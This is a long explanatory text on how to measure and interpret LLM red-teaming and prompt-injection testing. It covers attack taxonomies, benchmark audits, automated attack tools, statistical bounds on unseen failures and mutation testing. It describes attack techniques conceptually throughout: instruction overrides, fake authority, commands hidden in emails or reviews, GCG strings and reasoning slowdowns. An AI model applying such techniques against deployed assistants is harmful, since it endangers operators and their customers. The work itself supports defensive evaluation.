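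Techniques are harder to list than harms, because an attacker can phrase the same request in a vast number of ways. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) calculate that there are about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), which rules out trying them all. Their taxonomy of prompt injections, PIAtlas, therefore groups texts by the trick that makes the model obey. The six classes are overriding earlier instructions, faking the text's source, disguising the text, social pressure, fictional roles or situations, and dictating the form of the answer. A later 2026 version divides these classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

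PIAtlas leaves out where the attacker puts the text and what the attacker wants. A suite could therefore use all 34 techniques while hiding every injection in an email and always asking for the same password. Damianakis and Psounis also describe the six classes as a hypothesis that new attacks might refute. If someone discovers a new technique, the coverage of every existing suite falls even though the suites haven't changed.

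### An audit of public benchmarks

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks combined goals and techniques in one grid and used it to audit benchmarks. They took 932 papers, published between 2023 and the first half of 2026, from a database that Promptfoo maintains. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks, many of them duplicates under different names. GCG, the attack that computes a string of characters, had 29 names. Merging the duplicates left 2,521 distinct attacks, which the team sorted into a taxonomy of 507 attack types. The papers contain examples of 401 types. The team added the other 106 from the wider security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do.

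The grid's four rows are what the attacker achieves: harmful text (safety bypass), unauthorised actions (hijacking), stolen information (exfiltration), or a slow, expensive or useless service (disruption). The six columns are the kinds of defence the attack gets past. Instructional attacks override the model's instructions, persuasion targets its safety training, and obfuscation hides words from filters. Cross-modal attacks use images or sound. Indirect injection puts commands in documents or tool results that the model reads, and attacks on model internals interfere with the model's computation.

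The team then placed three main benchmarks on the grid by reading their documentation. HarmBench (H) combines 18 attack methods with 510 harmful behaviours. InjecAgent (I), with 1,054 cases, and AgentDojo (A), with 629, test whether agents obey commands hidden in their data. Each number in the table is a count of attack types, and the letters show which benchmarks test that cell.

| Goal | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
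|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together the three benchmarks test 6 of the 24 cells (25 percent), or 4 (17 percent) without the two that HarmBench tests only partly. Three other benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) add no new cells. The two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test the same two cells, although Iyer and colleagues write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common. HarmBench shares no cells with either agent benchmark.

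None of the six benchmarks tests disruption, although such attacks exist. OverThink, for example, makes reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens while still giving correct answers. A judge that reads the answers would find nothing wrong. A scanner has to record tokens, time or cost to detect the attack, and none of the six benchmarks does. Iyer and colleagues do cite a paper outside the six, BenchOverflow (2026), which measures how much excess text plain prompts can make a model produce.

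The 25 percent figure depends heavily on what one counts. The same three benchmarks cover three of the four goals (75 percent) and five of the six kinds of technique (83 percent), and the cells they test contain 409 of the 507 attack types (81 percent). Iyer and colleagues reject the count by attack type because it favours benchmarks that test what researchers have already studied most. Their objection is fair, but counting cells has a similar flaw, because it gives the only listed way to disrupt a service by obfuscation as much weight as all 108 types of persuasion that bypass safety training. Neither count measures how dangerous the attacks are. The finding that the three benchmarks don't test disruption at all is more reliable, because it holds however one divides the techniques.

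The team also chose the cells itself, and one of them looks wrong. The taxonomy lists no attack types in the cell for stealing information by indirect injection, and Iyer and colleagues call this a gap in the literature. But the cell counts as covered because InjecAgent has a set of data-stealing cases of this kind. The attack types that belong there are presumably in other cells.

To check the sorting, the team had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reclassify 200 of the attacks. It chose the same row for 94.5 percent of them and the same cell for 80.5 percent. Two human experts, working separately on 115 attacks, agreed on the cell for 86 percent, but for only 9 of the 15 that involved disclosing information. These figures measure how reliably people and models can sort attacks. They don't cover the benchmark audit, because the team placed the benchmarks on the grid by hand.

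A benchmark can also include a cell without testing it well. HarmBench has two methods for the cross-modal cell, where the taxonomy lists 53 attack types. Across the four cells it is supposed to cover, it has 18 methods for 364 types. If each method represents one type, HarmBench covers about 5 percent of them. A method may also be a poor version of the type it represents.

Finally, the audit did not examine private suites, or scanners such as garak and PyRIT. Garak's Leak Replay probes, for example, try to extract training data, which the taxonomy counts as disclosing information. The count of untested cells is an upper bound on the gap in public testing, not a lower bound as Iyer and colleagues call it, because examining more suites can only reduce the count. Some cells may also not matter to a given operator. For example, steering a model's activations, one of the attacks on internals,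 requires access to the model's inner workings, which the shop's customers don't have.

### Claims about a particular system

An operator usually cares more about whether its own system does what it should than about the whole field of attacks. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, took their list of claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, documents in which the developers describe each model's behaviour and safety tests. They found 56 claims about self-harm, violent content and bias, and judged that 29 could be tested by prompting the model. Most of the others concerned things a user cannot observe, such as internal processes or an evaluation that outsiders cannot repeat.

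They then selected 97 relevant prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and decided which claims each one tested. Of the 29 claims, 17 had at least one prompt that tested them. For the other 12, the benchmark had prompts about the same kind of harm, but none that tested the claim itself.

This gives a coverage of 59 percent of the testable claims, or 30 percent of all 56. A third possible figure is based on the 11 claims that, in the researchers' judgment, the model would break by complying with a request it had refused in another form. The 97 prompts tested nine of these, or 82 percent. They covered all eight of Claude's claims but only one of GPT-5.5's three, or 33 percent, because the two companies had made different claims.

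Both models refused more than 95 percent of the original prompts. A program then made small changes to the prompts, such as replacing a word or naming a different ethnic group, to test whether the refusals would hold. Three automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model complied after refusing the original, but people confirmed only 19 of them. In 159 cases, the change had removed the harmful intent, so complying was no longer a failure. An altered prompt can therefore stop testing the claim it is supposed to cover. In a sample of 150 altered prompts, 89 percent had kept their harmful intent, but the share was lower among the flagged cases because models are more likely to answer harmless prompts.

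The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims. One of the claims was that Claude gave no "unfair or stereotyped outputs" on a test of social bias. The researchers matched it to a request for racist slurs. Claude refused the original request but listed slurs when the program changed the group. That is clearly a failure, but it arguably doesn't contradict a claim about answers to a bias test. The three researchers often disagreed on such questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.64 on which prompts tested which claims and 0.46 on whether complying would contradict a claim.

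A list of published claims also lets the developer set the standard. If a company makes few claims, or vague ones, they are easy to cover. No system card mentions the shop's refunds or discounts, so the shop would have to write that part of the list itself.

### When only successful attacks count

Under the definitions so far, a weak probe can cover a technique as well as a strong one. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) avoids this by counting a technique only if at least one attack that uses it succeeds. For each of the 132 sub-techniques in PIAtlas, the paper's tool, AutoPI, has a language model write an injection suited to the task. If the injection fails, another model call diagnoses the failure, and AutoPI tries up to three variations. In its broadest setting, AutoPI makes up to 529 attempts per scenario and stops at the first success.

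The team tested AutoPI on AgentDojo, where a program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, AutoPI's successful attacks used 31 of the 34 techniques. Climbing the Hill, a rival attacker trained to succeed as often as possible, broke 87 percent of the scenarios, while AutoPI broke 43 percent. But the rival's successful attacks used only 21 techniques, and over 99 percent of those attacks included a claim of authority. The attack success rate therefore gave almost no idea of how varied the attacks were.

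AutoPI's coverage is measured against a list written by its own developers, and the tool also uses that list to write its attacks. To reduce this advantage, the paper uses three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 to label every attacker's successful texts without revealing which attacker produced them. The paper also uses two language-processing models to measure how much the texts differ, independently of the list. AutoPI tied with its closest rival, PIMiner, on one of these measures and lost to it on the other, but led on both in the scenarios that AgentDojo's standard attack could not break. AutoPI's attacks are therefore more varied when judged by its own list, but the advantage is less clear on the other measures.

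Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI covered only 9 of the 34 techniques. Part of the drop came from using 97 scenarios instead of 949 and requiring all three labels to agree instead of two, but the main reason was that Haiku resisted almost every attack, and AutoPI broke only six scenarios.

A robust target should not lower a tool's coverage if the purpose is to judge the tool. AutoPI would score zero against a model that resisted every attack, the same as a tool that sent only greetings. A report should therefore give two figures for the same list, the share of techniques that the tool tried and the share that worked. If AutoPI tries 30 of 34 techniques and none works, the result is 88 percent tried and zero percent successful, which reflects well on the target. The 31 techniques that worked against Qwen are separate evidence that the tool can write effective attacks of those kinds.

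However, the share that the tool tried is easy to inflate. Only 78 percent of the successful attacks from AutoPI's sweep of the list showed the technique that AutoPI had asked for. An attack may also never reach the model. If a scanner hides a command in a product review and the shop's assistant never opens the reviews, the attack hasn't tested the assistant.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records whether the agent retrieved the hidden text, considered it in planning, called the tool that the attacker wanted and caused the intended effect. Its map of results separates confirmed, partial, failed and untested attacks. A technique should count as tried only if the agent at least read the text.

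He and colleagues also report covering 98.4 percent of the agents' tools and all of their environments, such as mailboxes and calendars. These percentages are also fractions of lists, and high scores don't show how many techniques the tool tried. ASPIRE measures variety by counting distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment. According to Damianakis and Psounis, a version of ASPIRE that only refined known attacks had a success rate of 45.5 percent and found 24 combinations, while one that only explored had a success rate of 40 percent and found 81. But ASPIRE draws up new consequences and methods for each target, so there is no fixed total to divide the 81 by.

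### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run, so the program supplies the list and software testers don't have to invent one. Inozemtseva and Holmes studied code coverage in 2014 by drawing thousands of test suites of different sizes from five large Java programs. Bigger suites run more code and also find more faults, so coverage and fault-finding rise together even if coverage contributes little. Sion and April (2026) recount in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that when the researchers compared suites of the same size, coverage was no longer strongly correlated with finding faults. One reason is that a test can run a faulty line without checking what it does. Sion and April also cite evidence that catching deliberately altered versions of a program is correlated with catching real faults, which makes the mutation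 score, the share of altered versions caught, an alternative to coverage.

In 2017, Pei and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *DeepXplore*. Their measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The total is fixed, but the score depends on the threshold, and it counts neurons rather than behaviours, so a long, harmless novel might score higher than a short jailbreak. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the measure in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by generating test inputs designed to raise it. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. They studied image models, so the result may not hold for language models, but there is little reason to expect the measure to work better on them.

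The finding about code coverage partly applies to red-teaming suites, where size distorts comparisons in the same way. AutoPI's successes covered 31 techniques and PIMiner's covered 22, but when Damianakis and Psounis compared random sets of 98 successes from each, the averages were 22.9 and 20.4. This removed most of AutoPI's lead. A probe can also trigger a failure that the judge misses, much as a test can run a faulty line without detecting the fault.

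Low coverage is weaker evidence of missed faults in a language model than in a program. A test can't expose a fault in a line of code it never runs, but a role-play probe meant to elicit malware might accidentally make the shop's assistant reveal an order. Disruption is an exception, because a scanner that records neither token counts nor timing will miss a slowdown even if it causes one.

High coverage of attack techniques probably means less than high code coverage too, since researchers can agree on what counts as a line of code but not on what counts as a technique. A direct test would compare suites that have the same number of probes but different coverage, and count the known flaws each one finds. The comparison at 98 successes holds size fixed but counts techniques instead of flaws, so it cannot show whether a suite with more techniques finds more flaws.

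## What can be concluded when a scan finds nothing

Suppose the shop sends its assistant 300 probes, and a judge that makes no mistakes finds no failures. A high failure rate is then very unlikely, though the assistant may still fail sometimes. If it failed on one probe in ten, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be about 2 in 100 trillion. Statisticians have several ways to quantify this reasoning, all of which depend on where the probes came from.

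### The rule of three

If the assistant fails on 1 percent of probes, the chance that 300 independent probes all pass is 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent. Any higher failure rate makes a clean scan less likely. The shop can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For n probes the limit is roughly 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Drug researchers use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its use in medicine to 1975.

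The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is over many scans. If a tester applies the rule to many targets that fail slightly more than 1 percent of the time, at most one in 20 will pass all 300 probes and be wrongly judged to be below that rate. The 95 percent is not the probability that this particular assistant fails less than 1 percent of the time, which also depends on how likely that seemed before the scan.

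Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to red-teaming suites. A clean run on the 520 prompts of AdvBench puts the limit at 0.57 percent. Kaur also calculated how often a target would get a clean result despite having a given failure rate:

| True failure rate | 250 probes | 520 probes | 2,100 probes | 10,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
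| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A clean run of 520 probes is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. At the lower rate, a shop with 100,000 conversations a year would still have ten failures.

The limit applies only to the population from which the tester drew the probes. A clean run of 1,000 greetings gives the same 0.3 percent limit as a clean run of 1,000 attempts to extract customer data, but the limit from the first run applies only to greetings. Neither result limits the failure rate for prompts from real customers. As Kaur points out, the dangerous prompts could all be of a kind that the scanner almost never sends and customers send constantly.

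Most suites are not random samples. If researchers wrote a fixed list of 300 prompts, a clean run shows how the assistant responded to those 300, and the rule of three extends the result to other prompts only if one assumes the list is a random draw from some larger set. A scanner that has a language model write its attacks comes closer to random sampling, with the population being the attacks that model would write.

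The probes also have to be independent. The clean garak row of 840/840 gives a limit of 0.36 percent if every response counts separately, but 1.8 percent if only the 168 prompts count. The right figure depends on how similar the responses to one prompt are. As a first approximation, Kaur divides the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per group and ρ is their correlation, from 0 for unrelated responses to 1 for identical ones. With five responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the 840 responses count as 280 independent ones, and the limit is about 1.1 percent.

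Near-identical prompts cause the same problem. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checked its own 200 harmful queries and found that 38 were redundant, so a margin of error that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of 1.11. The effect is larger when a scan finds no failures, because the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/200 to 3/162, a factor of 1.23. An imperfect judge also raises the limit, by a quarter if it catches only 80 percent of failures.

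### Types of failure seen only once

After a shop fixes the failures that a scan found, it needs to know how likely it is to meet a type of failure that the scan missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to the same problem in fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Ecologists who trap insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but they can learn something about the missing ones from the species they caught exactly once. If most species turned up many times, the next insect probably belongs to a known species, but if many turned up only once, the traps probably missed others.

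The Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, makes this exact:

chance that the next probe shows a new type = (types seen exactly once) / (number of probes).

If 12 types of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 probes, the next probe has about a 1.2 percent chance of revealing a new type. Any of the 1,000 probes could have come last, and it would then have revealed a new type only if no other probe had shown that type. This is true of 12 of the 1,000.

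Böhme tested the approach by running a popular fuzzer, AFL, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though AFL uses earlier results to choose new inputs instead of sampling at random. This is encouraging for scanners that adapt their attacks, but Böhme calls the study preliminary, and it involved no language models.

If a scan finds no failures, the formula gives zero divided by 1,000, which is no help. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimator can still give an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error, if the shop counts all types of behaviour, not only failures. The shop could sort all 1,000 responses by what the assistant did, such as refusing, looking up an order or offering a discount. If 12 kinds of behaviour appeared exactly once, the chance that the next response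 shows a new kind is about 1.2 percent. The chance of a failure is then no higher, provided that any failure would count as a new kind of behaviour.

As with the rule of three, the number's meaning depends on who or what sent the inputs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, point out that when a fuzzer generates the inputs, the number estimates what the fuzzer would find next. When the inputs are reports from test users, the same fraction estimates how many future users will meet an unknown defect. The second estimate matters more for a release, because ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

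The paper describes the fraction as a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1 percent and the true value averaged 7.7 percent. But the estimate was at or above the true value in only 57 percent of the simulated tests, so the figure from a single test can easily be too low.

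Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit on the chance of a new type of failure that holds with a chosen level of confidence. Their method also accounts for testers who check the estimate after every probe and stop as soon as it looks low, which tends to happen during a lucky streak. It tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some threshold. The gambler gains a little whenever a session reveals nothing new and loses more when it does. Large winnings are very unlikely while the chance is still above the threshold, so the tester can stop once the winnings are large enough.

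They tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 types of failure. The chance that the next session would show a new type started at around 15 percent and fell slowly. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95 percent confidence that this chance was below 10 percent. Anyone who runs only a few hundred probes should be cautious, because even after 3,000 sessions nearly one in ten could still show a new type of failure.

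All of these estimates depend on what counts as a type. If the shop files its 12 rare failures under "privacy", it has one type seen 12 times, and the estimated chance of a new type falls from 1.2 percent to zero. If it treats every failure as unique, the estimate never falls. Li and colleagues suggest a practical definition: a failure is new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. They also warn that their limit ignores how much harm a failure does. A new type of failure could be a clumsy apology or a leaked customer database, and no amount of sampling can limit the expected damage if an extremely rare event could do unlimited harm.

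### Comparing the findings of two scanners

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists developed it to count animals. They mark and release some fish, for example, then check what share of a later catch is marked. Software researchers later applied it to inspections in which two people read the same document for defects.

Suppose one scanner finds 30 flaws in the shop's assistant, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second scanner found 12 of the first scanner's 30, or 40 percent. If it finds 40 percent of all flaws, its 20 flaws are 40 percent of 50. In general,

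estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both,

which here is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. The two scanners have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different flaws, so about 12 remain unseen.

This estimate assumes that the second scanner is no more likely to find a flaw the first one found than any other flaw. Scanners that share public probes violate this assumption. Suppose the assistant has 50 flaws, and both scanners include the same well-known jailbreaks, which reveal 10 of them. Of the other 40, the first scanner finds 20 and the second finds 10, with 5 in common, as expected by chance. The first scanner has then found 30 flaws and the second 20, with 15 in common. The estimate is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 flaws. Together the scanners have found 35, so the estimate implies that 5 remain, when 15 do. Two copies of the same scanner would overlap almost completely, and the estimate would imply that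 almost no flaws remain.

Two scanners with entirely different probes may also find the same flaws, because some flaws are easier to find than others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) therefore recommends statistical models in which defects differ in how easy they are to detect. But two scanners, like two inspectors in a software inspection, provide too little data for such models. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tested several models on real inspection data. With fewer than four inspectors, the models substantially underestimated the number of defects, and none was accurate enough.

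It is less clear how much real scanners overlap. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, and Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant region. But on two other measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. These comparisons don't show how often two scanners find the same flaw, so the shop would have to check that with its own results.

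The estimate can also be too high. If one scanner specialises in encoded text and the other in long conversations, they may have only one flaw in common, and the formula gives 600 flaws. If they have none in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate, so capture–recapture can't be used when both scans find nothing. When two similar scanners do find flaws, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. An estimate of 12 unseen flaws is a good reason to keep testing, but an estimate of zero is a poor reason to stop because some flaws may remain.

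### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A scan that finds no failures is still informative, because some probes come closer to working than others. A model may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. The Anthropic-led team used these probabilities to predict failures in a much larger set of prompts than they had tested.

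They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set rises in a regular way as the set grows. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts works one time in 10^6, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works one time in 10^4. Making the set ten times larger has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, so the most dangerous prompt will work about one time in 460 and one time in 60. To make a real forecast, the researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

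log(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b.

They then extend the line to the larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, predicts such a line for many kinds of data.

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. The team used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the probability, which is the dangerous mistake, 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores,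 underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. To save computing time, the team mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, although a model could give the same information in many other words. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku checked actual responses for a telltale keyword. The average error in that test was a factor of about 1.5, which suggests that the approach also works for the more important quantity, the probability that a model gives the information in any wording.

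*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare responses from fewer samples, without relying on a fixed sentence. The method alters the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful responses more often, then counts each harmful response in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 responses, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, which would otherwise take 10 to 20 times as many responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on small open models.

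They also used the measurements from 30 percent of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the worst results in the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. But the set consisted of 309 requests, each worded 25 ways, and was split at random, so nearly every request appeared in both parts. Predicting how a model will respond to a request it has not received in any wording is harder.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that avoids artificial prompts. It takes real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, deletes the last reply, and has the new model write it. An automated judge then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.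 When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time. A suite of prompts that had caused trouble before did so 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Teams that rely on a scanner therefore have reason to doubt that its results predict whether ordinary users will see more failures or fewer.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It also predicted 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations when the real figure was 35.2, mainly because the simulated tools did not behave like the real ones. A clean simulation still cannot rule out misbehaviours rare enough to be missed in a sample of its size. The team set its threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, which by the rule of three corresponds to 100,000 clean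 conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise criticises the simulation for losing precision as failures become rarer.

### The objection that attackers search

Critics can accept all of this mathematics and still deny that it says much about security. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Each estimate describes what would happen if the tester kept drawing inputs from the same source.
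2. An attacker does not draw inputs from that source, but looks for one that works and learns from each failure.
3. An input can be so rare that no sample would ever contain it and still be easy for an attacker to find.
4. Therefore, a low estimate puts no limit on an attacker's chance of success.

There is good evidence that rare inputs can be easy to find. GCG routinely finds strings that would practically never turn up in a random sample of text. Even ordinary rewording can turn up an input that gets a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues found that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, would respond harmfully to one request for help with spreading xenophobia about once in a million tries. They had another model reword the request 25 times, without trying to elicit a harmful answer, and one of the new wordings got one 19 percent of the time.

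The second premise does not hold for every attacker. Some paste in a jailbreak they found online, and a random sample of such jailbreaks would give a fair estimate of how often these attackers succeed. However, Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to sample from. Jones and colleagues restrict their forecasts to attackers who do not adapt, and adaptive attackers also change over time.

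Most of the shop's customers are not attackers, though, and the estimates do apply to failures they run into by accident, such as being given someone else's address. If the shop replays 3,000 randomly chosen customer conversations and finds no failures, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such conversations go wrong.

A tester can also use the estimates to decide when to stop sending the same kind of probe. If exactly one type of failure has appeared only once in 10,000 probes, the tester can expect to send about 10,000 more before finding a new type, and would do better to write a different kind of probe. Böhme made this argument about Google, which gave each of its fuzzing projects roughly the same amount of computing time even though some stopped making progress within hours. A low estimate means that this source of probes is unlikely to find much more, but another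 source may still find many new types of failure.

Replacing sampling with a search does not remove the uncertainty either. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck, so a search that finds nothing still has to be interpreted. Kaur counts a whole attack campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous answer, has completed one trial, and a second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the shop can be 95 percent confident that campaigns of this kind succeed less than 26 percent of the time.

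One failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a system is safe if the campaign would probably have broken an unsafe system but not a safe one. In Kaur's example, a campaign breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. After a failure, someone who had thought the two equally likely should be 90 percent sure that the system is safe. If the campaign also breaks 85 percent of safe systems, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe one, and the same person should be 60 percent sure. Learning which case applies requires running the campaign against a system with a known weakness, which Kaur calls a positive control, and against a sound one.

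## Mutation testing and planted flaws

In mutation testing, software testers deliberately put bugs into a working program and count how many their tests catch. The planted bugs serve as positive controls. The method goes back to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward's *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). Applied to garak or PyRIT, it would show which flaws the scanner finds among those known to be present.

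### Testing the tests

A *mutant* is a copy of a system deliberately altered to contain a flaw. For ordinary software, a tool makes mutants automatically by following rules called mutation operators, such as "replace a plus sign with a minus sign" or "delete a line". The tester then runs the same tests on the original program and on every mutant. If a test passes on the original and fails on a mutant, it has detected that mutant.

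The lecture notes *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, a and b. The function returns a if a < b and otherwise returns b. One mutant checks whether a > b instead. Another always returns b. A test that asks for the smaller of 2 and 1 catches the first mutant, which returns 2, but not the second, because b is the right answer. A test that asks for the smaller of 1 and 2 catches both.

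The notes also include a mutant that checks whether a ≤ b. No test can catch it, because the change only matters when the numbers are equal, and then either is correct. Testers call this an *equivalent mutant* and leave it out of the *mutation score*:

mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

The test with 2 and 1 scores 1 / (3 − 1), or 50 percent, and the test with 1 and 2 scores 100 percent. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out bugs, because a function that always returned `a` would pass the test with 1 and 2.

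Equivalent mutants are a problem because no procedure can identify all of them. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) proved in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that a method for automatically generating tests that catch every non-equivalent mutant could also be used to decide whether a mutant is equivalent to the original, which is impossible for most programming languages. In practice, people inspect the surviving mutants or accept some error. Earlier studies estimated that 5 to 20 percent of mutants are equivalent, according to Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*.

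Real bugs are usually more complicated than a reversed sign, so mutation testing needs two assumptions. The *competent programmer hypothesis* holds that programmers write programs that are either correct or close to a correct one. The *coupling effect* is that tests which catch all the simple errors also catch most of the complex ones. Budd and colleagues proved coupling for some very restricted kinds of program. They also found a counterexample, a program with four yes-or-no inputs. Tests on eight of the 16 possible input combinations caught every mutant, yet a different program matched the original on all eight but gave a different output on another. Whether coupling holds for real software therefore has to be tested experimentally.

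### Whether artificial faults stand in for real ones

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants of the fixed code. For each bug, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposed it. If mutants are good stand-ins for real bugs, the suite with that test should also catch more mutants, and it did for 73 percent of the bugs.

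In 480 such before-and-after pairs, the mutation score rose in 75 percent, while code coverage, the share of lines run by the tests, rose in only 46 percent. Where coverage stayed the same, the mutation score still rose in 59 percent of pairs. But the increases were very small, because a bug typically had only about two mutants coupled to it. A mutation score may therefore barely change when a test suite becomes able to catch a serious bug.

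Google has used mutation testing since 2014. During code review, its system shows programmers individual mutants that their tests failed to catch, rather than computing a score. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, examined 1,502 high-priority bugs. For 70 percent of them, the system would have shown a surviving mutant when the bug was introduced, and the test later written for the bug caught that mutant.

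Petrović and colleagues examined 50 of the remaining Google bugs by hand. A stronger or additional mutation operator might have helped with 27, but they saw no obvious operator for the other 23, which included subtle configuration changes and mistakes in the specification. They note that mutation testing helps check whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the correct algorithm. If the sample is representative, mutation testing cannot reach about 14 percent of all the bugs. Just and colleagues found no suitable operator for 63 of their 357 bugs.

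Other studies found a weaker connection. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 144 real faults with 32,002 mutants on a stricter scale, based on how many tests fail and why. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, and only 10 percent of the mutants were strongly coupled to any fault. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examined tests written by language models. The correlation between mutation score and detection of real bugs was about 0.5 (1 is perfect) under one way of combining the results, and only weak under another.

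A software test suite with a high mutation score is probably better at finding real bugs than one with a low score, but a score of 90 percent doesn't mean the tests find 90 percent of real bugs. A mutation score for a red-teaming tool would deserve at least as much caution, since nobody has done the equivalent of these studies for language models.

### Altering the probes is something else

Fuzzers and red-teaming tools also "mutate" things, but they alter the test rather than the system. *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes a tool that looks for prompt injections in agents. It starts with a request, such as checking the mailbox, and rewrites it based on what the agent does. One rewrite might come from a new employee who needs a lot of old correspondence, and another might mention an urgent fraud investigation. The tool also revises its rewriting rules, keeping the ones that worked. Moshood and colleagues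 likewise altered prompts to test developers' claims.

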